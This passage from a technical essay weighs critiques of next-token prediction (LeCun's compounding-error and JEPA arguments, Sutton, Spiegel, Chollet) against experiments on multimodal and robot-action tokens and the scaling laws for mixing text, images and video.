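Robot developers have begun to use such data, partly for this reason. π0.7 is trained on attempts by earlier robot models, including failures, as well as on demonstrations by people. Those models had no private information about what was in the drawer, so their choices are less misleading to imitate. To avoid copying the failures, Ai and colleagues label each attempt with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time, a user can then request fast, top-quality work with no mistakes. Ortega and colleagues had warned that asking for an outcome in this way can also cause self-delusion. For example, a model trained only on the tickets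 of lottery winners would pick some numbers and predict a win. In tests of π0.7, though, the mixed data improved the robot's performance when the labels were present, so luck and hidden facts probably play a small part in the tasks it learned. Collecting more attempts is slow because a robot has to physically carry out each one, and a better tokeniser doesn't speed that up.

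## Arguments that token prediction fails whatever the tokens stand for

No tokeniser can fix a model that treats its own guesses as an expert's choices, and critics think there are other such problems. Some object to the training objective (predicting recorded data), some to the architecture (a transformer that produces one token after another), and some to the fact that a model's weights stop changing once its developers release it. A developer can change any one of these and keep the rest, so an objection can be right without ruling out most of the method.

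### Compounding error

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, gave a one-line argument that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed". The slides note that tokens can also represent image patches or speech segments, and the argument doesn't depend on what they represent. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

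P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He showed the formula again in September 2025, adding the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Independence is one of three assumptions that Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds in the formula. The others are that e is the same for every token and that a model never recovers from an error. Dropping the last one makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a probability r, at each later token, of getting back on track. Its chance of being on track after n tokens is

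r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r)) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 this gives:

| Chance of recovery at each token (r) | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% |

These are the chances that a model ends up right, even if it makes mistakes along the way, which is what matters for a question with one final answer. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the essayist Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so its probability of error can fall as well as rise. Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model can't roll back an early error by itself, and a proof in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier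 mistake. This assumption fits action tokens better than text, because some physical mistakes, such as a robot dropping a glass, can't be undone.

LeCun could say that his definition already covers this, because a slip that can still lead to a correct answer hasn't taken the model outside the set of correct answers. But then e is the rate of only those errors that rule out a correct answer, and there is no particular reason to think that rate is near 1%.

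Experiments suggest that errors in ordinary LLMs can compound faster than LeCun's formula predicts, because one error makes the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list assigning a number to each of a set of common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The model Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, and fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the history. Making the models larger didn't eliminate this effect.

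Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier total was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If LeCun's formula applied to each addition, that would mean about one fatal error in 9,750 additions. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under the formula, small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

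Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, compared formulas with data from about 200,000 prompts, covering repetitive tasks such as reversing lists and adding long numbers. The constant-error formula fitted badly, apparently because errors at different tokens are correlated. Their replacement has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

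a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If the error rate were constant, 63% accuracy at length 100 would mean 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. So the models are more reliable on short tasks than LeCun's formula implies, but their accuracy falls faster as tasks get longer. The replacement formula fitted most of the eight tasks well but failed completely on one.

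Correction from outside the model can be enough to prevent this deterioration. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A program asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and has a single wrong rival, the right one wins with probability

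1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each move has a 99% chance of being right and there is no voting, the chance of getting every move right is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. Requiring a three-vote lead raises that chance to 34%, and requiring a four-vote lead raises it to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was below 1%, and with a three-vote lead the system made every move correctly.

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Voting works only if repeated attempts don't tend to make the same mistake, and many tasks don't divide into such small steps with answers that a program can compare. Still, the network was an ordinary LLM, and adding a loop and a vote count is not a major redesign. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting on finished outputs helped very little, so it seems important to correct each step before the next one depends on it.

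Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, arguing that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context and that these account for most of the risk of error. But if the share stays at 9%, the chance that the whole text is right still falls exponentially with its length. If only those tokens can be wrong, and e = 0.01 for each, a text of 1,000 tokens comes out right about 40% of the time. Their more optimistic curves assume that the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they haven't measured.

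*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) presents a more careful version of LeCun's worry. It considers the case in which no model of the chosen kind can match the data exactly, and examines how many times worse the trained model may be than the best model of that kind. For any objective of the next-token type, that factor must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, although other methods could avoid this in principle. This limitation of the training objective applies to robots that imitate demonstrations as well as to text, but it is far milder than exponential decay.

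### Continuous, noisy signals

In July 2026 LeCun wrote that continuous, noisy signals are "completely out of reach of current generative models". According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable than language. The Harvard slides give as reasons that probabilities are intractable for high-dimensional continuous data and that a generative model has to predict every detail of the world.

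The claim about intractability is the weaker one. Take a video frame of 256 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. There are 8,192²⁵⁶ = 2³³²⁸ possible frames, a number with 1,002 digits. A model that gave each whole frame a score would have to add up the scores of all of them to turn one score into a probability. Token prediction avoids the sum by factorising:

P(frame) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₂₅₆ | x₁, …, x₂₅₅)

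Each factor is a choice among 8,192 entries, so the network computes 256 × 8,192, or about 2.1 million, probabilities for a frame. Together these define a probability for every possible frame without the frames having to be listed. They also avoid blurring two possible futures, just as discrete action tokens avoid averaging two ways round an obstacle. Once the model has drawn a token that puts a rolling ball on the left, it can choose remaining tokens that fit. The drawback, according to *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), is that the model commits to one token at a time, which exposes it to the compounding-error argument.

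LeCun's complaint about detail is harder to answer. In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, 240 of a frame's tokens might show leaves, each with 4 bits of uncertainty that no model could remove, and 16 might show the car, with 1 bit each. Learning to predict the car's movement perfectly would remove 16 of the frame's 976 bits of uncertainty, or 1.6%. The model may use much of its capacity on the statistics of leaves before it learns to do this.

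But text is full of unpredictable detail too. Nobody can predict what a novelist will call a minor character, yet LLMs have learned grammar and a good deal of reasoning from novels and web pages. Once a model has learned the right odds for an unpredictable token, training on that token no longer shifts the parameters in any consistent direction. A tokeniser also discards some of the leaves' detail in advance. Unpredictable detail therefore makes learning from video less efficient, perhaps much less, but the argument doesn't show that such learning is "completely out of reach".

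### How a JEPA leaves detail out

LeCun's alternative is the JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next. The slides for his September 2025 talk, LeCun (2025), write x for the current observation, y for the later one and a for an action:

s_x = Enc(x), s_y = Enc(y), p_y = Pred(s_x, a)

Training reduces the distance between the prediction p_y and the summary s_y. It also adjusts the encoder, Enc, so the summary can omit whatever the predictor cannot predict, such as the leaves.

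This creates an obvious way to cheat. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every frame, the prediction is always perfect and the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A next-token model can't do it, because its targets are fixed data. One remedy is VICReg, a 2021 method that LeCun helped to develop, which adds two penalties to the prediction error. For a batch of summaries with d components each, they are

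variance penalty = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ)

covariance penalty = (1/d) Σ C_ij², over all pairs i ≠ j

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of component j across the batch and C_ij is the covariance of components i and j. If every summary is (0, 0), both standard deviations are 0 and the variance penalty is at its maximum of 1. If half the summaries are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1), the variance penalty disappears, but the two components carry the same information and the covariance penalty is 1. The encoder can escape both penalties only by making its components vary and differ from one another.

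Another remedy is to produce the target summaries with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. In his Harvard slides, LeCun admits about this family of methods that "we don't completely understand why it works".

A JEPA tends to omit what it can't predict, even when it matters. For example, whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb is hard to predict but important to a driver. LeCun's full design therefore has an extra variable, z, for whatever the present doesn't determine. Training limits how much information z can hold so that it doesn't simply contain the answer. A JEPA also can't write or draw without further parts. Meta's V-JEPA 2 needed an LLM attached to it to answer questions about video, as the abstract in Language Log mentions.

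V-JEPA 2 is a transformer that takes in video as patches. LeCun's dispute with the tokenisation reply is therefore narrower than his rhetoric suggests. He accepts dividing sensory input into tokens and processing them with the architecture that LLMs use, but objects to training a model to reproduce those tokens.

### Planning

The planning objection is that LLMs don't predict the results of their actions, so they can't choose actions by their results. LeCun's answer is a world model, because "you can use that for planning," as Brown University quotes him. His method looks for the sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T that minimises

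C(s₂) + C(s₃) + … + C(s_T₊₁), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and C measures how far a state is from the goal and adds a penalty for anything unsafe. For long tasks he wants several levels of planning. For a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, the top level would plan to reach an airport and catch a flight, and a lower level would plan how to get downstairs and find a taxi.

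One of his reasons for denying that LLMs can plan is that a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem. That is true, but a model can write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each adds another round of computation. It can also go back and try again. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers let GPT-4 explore and abandon several lines of reasoning, its success rate on a number puzzle rose from 4% to 74%.

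Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) give better evidence against the training objective in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. They used a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one point and the model must write down the path to a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, since it requires following the paths to their ends. In ordinary training, the model is given the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next point, so from the second step on it can look up which point connects to the previous one. It learns this shortcut and never learns to choose the first step, so with five paths it is right about one time in five. Writing the path backwards, from the goal to the start, makes the puzzle easy, which shows that the network had the capacity to solve it.

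It isn't clear how far this applies to large models. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes evidence that transformers form internal units larger than a token although they train on single tokens. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, often chose candidate rhymes before it began the second line. When they suppressed the word "rabbit" inside the network, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is planning, if only over a few words, whereas the argument in LeCun's slides implies that a model like Claude can't plan its answer.

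A transformer can learn to predict the results of actions from the camera frames in a robot's log. A user can then propose several commands, have the model predict the frames that would follow each, and pick the command with the best predicted result. This is LeCun's procedure with tokens in place of summaries. Most LLMs don't work this way, but using tokens doesn't prevent it. The self-delusion problem still applies if the commands in the log came from someone who had information the model lacks.

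Errors also compound in LeCun's procedure, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Engineers usually deal with this by carrying out only the first action, looking at what happened and planning again. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ leaves out this kind of recovery for LLMs.

### Learning from experience

Sutton objects mainly to where the data come from. He and David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained on human records can't get far beyond what people already know. In their view, reinforcement learning from human ratings doesn't solve this, because the rater judges an answer before anyone has tried it, and a good idea that the rater doesn't appreciate gets a low score. They want rewards that come from the world, such as an exam result or a measured level of carbon dioxide. They also want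 each system to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, whereas a chatbot handles short, separate conversations.

Tokenising more modalities doesn't address any of this, because a video of somebody else's experience is still a human record. But the argument counts against training by imitation alone, and developers no longer train that way. One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof was built around a pretrained language model, so if it shows what learning from experience can achieve, it also shows that a token predictor can learn that way.

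The demand for continual learning is harder to meet. In work published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks that each involved telling two kinds of picture apart. A standard network got up to 89% right on early tasks, but it gradually lost the ability to learn. By the 2,000th task it got 77% right, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a small number of little-used units during training prevented the decline. So developers can't rely on ordinary training methods to keep working if they just leave training running, though the fix in this case was fairly simple and didn't require abandoning neural networks.

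Qureshi and colleagues call the lack of persistent memory and agency in LLMs "architectural, not parametric", meaning that making the models larger won't supply them. They are probably right about size, but the transformer architecture doesn't require frozen weights. Developers freeze them partly because of the problem Dohare and colleagues found, and partly because a model that changes with every user is difficult to test. An LLM with frozen weights can still keep notes and read them later. This works well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but presumably much less well for skills like riding a bicycle, because people don't learn those from notes. Sutton is describing a real gap in current systems, but he hasn't shown that prediction is a bad way to start.

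### Embodiment and the joining of modalities

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued most directly against the tokenisation reply in his 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient. He argues that an AGI must be able to repair a car or untie a knot, and that adding vision and action to a language model is "sure to fail in the near term" as a way to build one.

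Part of his case is that many physical problems aren't problems of symbol manipulation. People can play Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. This is a good argument against relying on text, but it is weak against tokens because the numbers sent to a robot's motors are symbols too. A robot that receives the right numbers does sweep the floor, so the question is whether a network can learn to produce them.

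Spiegel also argues that next-token training rewards the easiest rule that works, which may not be a model of the world. A transformer trained on Othello games seems to track the board, but researchers found that it relied on rules such as "if the token for B4 does not appear before A4", then B4 is empty, which isn't true in every game. He suspects that LLMs likewise rely only on which words go together when they state that fridges don't fit inside apples. This may well describe some of what LLMs do, but any training objective rewards shortcuts, including a JEPA's, as the problem of collapse shows. More varied data make shortcuts less reliable, and Spiegel gives no reason why they would always remain easier to learn than a model of the world.

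Spiegel's most original argument is about how developers combine modalities. They often train a separate encoder for each one and map the results into a shared space, which can look like a space of concepts. Spiegel argues that the shared vector leaves out important details, which a separate decoder for each modality has to fill in. If so, "glass" may have one meaning in the decoder that writes text and another in the decoder that moves a robot's arm. He adds that one picture can have many correct captions, and one instruction many correct movements, so pulling matched pairs towards a single point distorts both.

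Several systems fit this description. Emu3.5's optional diffusion decoder fills in lettering that its tokens don't fully specify, and π0.7 has a separate network for movement. Emu3 fits less well because it learned text and images together, although BAAI trained its visual tokeniser separately. Next-token prediction also avoids the problem with multiple captions, because it can give each of them some probability. Spiegel's point about pairs applies mainly to encoders like SigLIP 2, which learn by matching pictures with captions.

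Spiegel also uses Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" to argue against joining modalities. Sutton argued that researchers should build in methods of discovery rather than their own ideas about how the world is organised, and Spiegel says that dividing data into text, images and actions is one of those ideas. He would prefer one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. But this is quite close to what supporters of tokenisation say they want, and Gato already used a single network to write captions and move a robot arm. If Spiegel's diagnosis is correct, it favours Emu3's approach over joining finished parts, and it doesn't count against predicting tokens.

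His complaint about data still holds. Scaling worked for language because people had already written the text, and he says a similar approach to AGI would need "forms of embodiment data that we simply don't have". The 10,000 hours of robot data used for FAST make that hard to dispute. This is the earlier doubt about whether the extra data in premise 3 exist, and collecting more data could resolve it.

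### Adapting to something new

In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it had practiced. By this measure, a model that has seen a million similar problems shows little intelligence by solving another. In a 2024 talk, he argued that LLMs mostly reuse patterns from their training, and that many of their apparent improvements were brittle fixes by human annotators.

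François Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, consists of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, so 900 tokens can record it in full. Tokenising other modalities does not help with this test, because the tokens already contain all the information in the grids.

For years, scaling alone barely improved scores on this test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%, or 87% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough. He guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which would bring it closer to his proposal to combine neural networks with a search for programs. In the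 ARC Prize team's early trials on a harder second version of the test, o3 scored only about 4%, but later models have done much better.

The results support Chollet on the size claim, since making models larger without changing how they trained or answered had hardly raised the score. They count strongly against the prediction claim, because o3 solved unfamiliar puzzles even though it still produces one token after another and its weights stay fixed while it works. It is fair to reply that reinforcement learning means o3 no longer "only predicts tokens", but then the prediction claim doesn't apply to most of the leading models of 2026 either. Chollet's remaining point is that o3 is less efficient than people, who can solve many of these puzzles after a few minutes' thought and no special training. o3 needed 172 times as much computation to get from 76% to 87%.

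## Training experiments on what other modalities add

Premise 3 of the tokenisation reply is that more data make a model better at prediction. Adding pictures and sounds might only make the model better at predicting pictures and sounds. For the reply to succeed, a model trained on several modalities should also be able to do things that a text model of the same size can't, and ideally some of the gain should carry over to tasks outside the new modality. Since 2020, several groups have tested this by training hundreds of fairly small models from scratch under controlled conditions.

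### Scaling laws for images, video and sound

At OpenAI, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict pictures, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems one token at a time. The loss always followed the same kind of curve:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of computation, and the other three are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each kind of data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the data would be even to a perfect model. The second term is the reducible loss, which follows a power law, so multiplying x by ten always shrinks it by the same factor.

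For video, L∞ was 0.95 and α was 0.14. The fitted reducible loss is 0.22 after one petaflop-day of computation (a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second), 0.16 after ten and 0.12 after a hundred, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by about 28%. The clips were tiny (16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels), but the result was early evidence that a transformer learns other kinds of token in much the way it learns text.

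When the OpenAI group retrained its image models to recognise objects, recognition kept improving with model size even after the loss on images had nearly stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss apparently reflect much of what a model needs to learn for recognition. This is encouraging for learning from prediction, but it also fits LeCun's complaint that a model has to learn a lot of detail before it learns what matters.

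These were mostly separate models for separate kinds of data. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied what happens when two kinds share a network. They ran over 250 experiments at Meta with discrete tokens for text, images, speech, code and even molecules, and fitted

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ/N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ/(|Dᵢ| + |Dⱼ|)^βᵢⱼ

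The bracket gives the average loss of two separate models with N parameters each, trained on the datasets Dᵢ and Dⱼ. Cᵢⱼ is the most that the two modalities can gain from each other, and the last two terms are the loss added by sharing one model, which falls as the model and the data grow. The modalities compete if the added loss exceeds the gain, and there is synergy if the gain is larger. The point where the two are equal is the "competition barrier". For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model did cross it. In smaller models, one modality could stall while the other improved. A 2.7-billion-parameter model made almost no progress on speech for about 15,000 training steps.

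By this account, sharing gets easier with size. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same literature, that vision improves more slowly than language and interferes with it at larger scales. The formula can't settle the disagreement, partly because it describes an average, which could hide one modality gaining at the other's expense. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that several studies of this type mixed plain text into captioned images. This changes both the amount of data and the share that is paired, so the effect of pairing can't be isolated.

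Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple and the Sorbonne trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025). The models had 300 million to 4 billion active parameters and were trained on captioned images, web pages with pictures, and plain text. The loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is the amount of computation. For GPT-3, a pure text model, the exponent was −0.048, so in both cases ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Feeding in images as plain patches worked about as well as using a separate vision encoder, and slightly better in small models. But the models used images only as context for predicting text, so the results don't show how well a model can learn to predict images.

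### Whether pictures help or harm text

Tong and colleagues trained Transfusion-type models, which predict the next token of text and remove noise from images, using 1.5 billion parameters for each token. One version trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and others trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of pictures or video. Adding plain video left perplexity on web text unchanged or slightly lower, while adding captioned images raised it slightly. The researchers attribute the increase to the captions rather than the pictures, because captions read unlike ordinary web pages, and the caption collections least like web text raised perplexity the most. On a second, less familiar collection of text, all the multimodal versions did slightly worse than the text-only one.

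The multimodal versions processed twice as many tokens, so the experiment shows that a developer willing to do the extra training can add video without making the model worse at text, but gives little reason to think that video makes it better. In separate runs with 10²¹ operations, the multimodal model did slightly better than the text-only one, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6. With a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few of the network's many small sub-networks for each token, it did slightly worse, at 12.3 against 12.0, so the true effect is probably close to zero.

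*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports a cleaner test. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in their image input, with one receiving image patches and the other a blank placeholder for each patch. Both got the same captions in the same order, which removes the problem with captions. Each full run used 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text, and the models ranged from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters.

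The loss on plain text never differed by more than 0.13%. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, logic, mathematics and coding, were also nearly the same. The pictures did help with the text that accompanied them, and this advantage grew from about 3.4% to 8.1% as computation increased 24-fold. Even so, the larger models showed no noticeable gain on text in general.

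Some apparent benefits of mixing modalities have nothing to do with knowledge of the world. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers at Meta and Oxford trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of images, and varied what the images showed. Compared with text alone, natural photographs raised text perplexity by 0.075 and video raised it by 0.052. Random noise lowered it by 0.183, and squares of a single colour lowered it by 0.211, even though a model can't learn anything useful about language from such squares. The researchers explain the harm from photographs as competition for the network's capacity. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the squares gave better results than no images.

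The effect also depended on which weights the modalities shared. When text and images shared all their weights, even plain squares raised text perplexity by 0.272. The improvement of 0.211 appeared only when they shared attention but had separate feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token on its own. Separating all the weights removed the effect. At least some competition between modalities therefore comes from a flaw in the model's design that engineers can fix.

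In the newest large study, *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on discrete tokens for text, images and audio. Text and vision interfered with each other, vision interfered strongly with audio, and audio had almost no effect on either. These results disagree with those of Tong and colleagues, perhaps partly because the image data consisted of captioned pictures. Discrete tokens may be another cause, since Zhou and colleagues had already found that adding image tokens to a text model's vocabulary raised its perplexity more than adding diffusion did. If discrete tokens are a cause, interference is greatest for the purest form of the tokenisation reply, in which every modality becomes entries in one vocabulary.

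### Spatial reasoning without a picture

Averages can hide gains on particular tasks, so Wu and colleagues also tested their models on 15 benchmarks of spatial reasoning, again using text alone. The questions include where an object is after a series of moves and how to get from one place to another. Among the largest models, the version trained with pictures scored 44.25% and the version trained with blanks scored 39.87%.

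This is some of the best evidence for the reply, because training on images improved results on tests that contain no images. The gains were most consistent in locating objects, navigation and planning, and much less consistent in geometry and physical common sense. In Blocksworld, where the model must write a complete list of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, it scored 27.6% when trained with pictures and 21.0% when trained without them.

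Pictures had a modest effect compared with scale. The version with blanks rose from 15.1% at the smallest model size to 39.9% at the largest, so size and words added about 25 points and pictures about four. The advantage from pictures also didn't grow smoothly with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 at 590 million and 874 million, and negative at one size. There was apparently only one run for each condition, so some of this must be chance.

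In Blocksworld, models trained with pictures produced fewer legal plans that stopped short of the goal than models trained without them (523 against 1,121), but more plans that failed because of an impossible move (882 against 427). Many of these moves were attempts to pick up a block with another on top of it. This is surprising, because seeing the blocks might be expected to prevent that mistake. Perhaps still photographs show how a stack looks but not what happens when somebody pulls on the bottom block.

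### What text does for vision

The evidence that training on language improves vision is clearer than the evidence for the reverse. The Meta and Oxford group trained models on a trillion tokens each and varied how they divided that budget among plain text, describing images, and generating images. Some results are below. Higher scores are better, and GenEval measures how well generated pictures match a request.

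| Text | Describing images | Generating images | Language tests | Questions about pictures | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 41.9% | 32.7% | 0.148 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 46.6% | 37.0% | 0.219 |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 46.9% | 38.5% | 0.237 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.204 |

The model with 10% text in its training data had three times as many visual tokens as the one with 70%, yet it did worse on both visual tasks. Those tasks, answering a question and following a request, also require language. But in another experiment, adding text to a fixed amount of image data also improved the modelling of images generated without a request. This looks like knowledge transferring from text to images, and the researchers connect it with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but their own control weakens that interpretation. Nonsense text made of single letters repeated a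 few times improved the image loss more than real web text did, though it can't have contained any information about what things look like.

Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of general data answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This was true whether the general data were text, captioned images or unlabelled video.

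Learning to generate images did little to improve language or image understanding. When the Meta and Oxford group added as many as 200 billion tokens of image generation to a fixed amount of other training, scores on language and on questions about pictures rose and fell slightly, with no trend. This is some evidence against designs like Emu3, which are supposed to learn about the world partly by predicting images. It fits LeCun's view that reproducing detail is a poor way to learn.

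An experiment with computer-drawn scenes of simple solids complicates that conclusion. The researchers removed every mention of a colour or shape, such as yellow, from the captions and questions, but left yellow objects in the examples the model learned to draw. The model could then draw yellow objects but couldn't answer questions about them. Once the researchers restored the missing examples, it learned to answer much faster than a model trained without the colour. Its average accuracy over the relearning period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher for the colours and shapes tested. So learning to draw had taught the model something that it couldn't use to answer questions until it had examples connecting the colour to the word.

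Transfer from describing to drawing followed a different pattern. A model trained on spatial relations, sizes and counts only through captions and questions drew them better than one never trained on them. Colours and shapes didn't transfer at all. Putting modalities into one sequence therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use a concept learned in one modality in the others.

### Navigation learned mostly from general video

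LeCun wants a model that predicts what follows an action, and Sutton complains that LLMs don't predict what the world will do. Tong and colleagues tested how much of this ability comes from ordinary video. They gave a model four frames from a mobile robot's recording and a movement, written in plain text as a distance and a turn. The model then predicted the view from the new position, without special action tokens or a separate component for handling movement.

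The researchers then used these predictions to plan. A program generated 120 eight-step routes, each covering two seconds of travel, and the model predicted the frames along each one. The program picked the five routes whose last predicted frames looked most like a picture of the goal, and averaged them. This is essentially LeCun's planning procedure, carried out with a network that also predicts text token by token.

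Doubling the navigation data from 50 to 100 billion tokens improved the planned routes moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of other data instead improved them more. Unlabelled video helped most, but captioned images and even plain text also helped. In another test, the total stayed at 200 billion tokens while the share of navigation data varied from 0.1% to 25%. Accuracy hardly improved once navigation data exceeded 1% of the total.

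One per cent is still a substantial amount of data, at 2 billion tokens, or around 1.5 million examples with five frames of 256 tokens each. Still, the result supports the tokenisation reply, because it suggests that a relatively small amount of data with recorded actions can let a model make use of a large amount without them. It partly answers Spiegel's complaint that the necessary embodiment data don't exist. The model also produced plausible frames for commands unlike any in the navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!", though the researchers show selected examples rather than a success rate.

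Navigation is probably a favourable case. Footage from someone walking through a market shows how a scene changes as the viewpoint moves, which is almost all the model has to predict here. Such footage would presumably help much less with skills that depend on touch. The researchers also tested the planned routes only by comparing them with those the robots had taken in the recordings. No robot drove a planned route, so an early error could not put one somewhere unexpected.

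### How much data vision needs

To find out how much data each modality needs, Tong and colleagues compared models trained with equal computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a budget of 10²¹ operations, a developer can train 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, 2 billion on 83 billion, or 4 billion on 42 billion. A model that is too small can't absorb the data, and one that is too large doesn't see enough of it. Plotted against the logarithm of N, the final loss is therefore roughly U-shaped, and the bottom of a fitted parabola gives the best size for that budget. The researchers repeated this for several budgets and drew a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes. Its slope is the exponent a in

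N_best ∝ C^a and D_best ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

They did this separately for the loss on text and the loss on images. The table includes comparable figures from two of the other studies.

| Study and design | Loss measured on | a (model size) | b (data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
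| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Shukor and colleagues, ordinary | Text, with and without images | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Shukor and colleagues, mixture of experts | Text, with and without images | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture of experts | Text | 0.65 | 0.35 |

With ten times the computation, the best ordinary text model in the first two rows is 3.0 times as large and trains on 3.4 times as many tokens. The best ordinary image model is only 2.3 times as large but trains on 4.3 times as many tokens. A network shared by text and images must use one size for both. For a model with N parameters, the best number of tokens grows as N^(b/a), which is N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for images. The best number of image tokens, relative to text tokens, therefore grows as N^0.57. This ratio is 14 times as large at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51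 times as large at a trillion.

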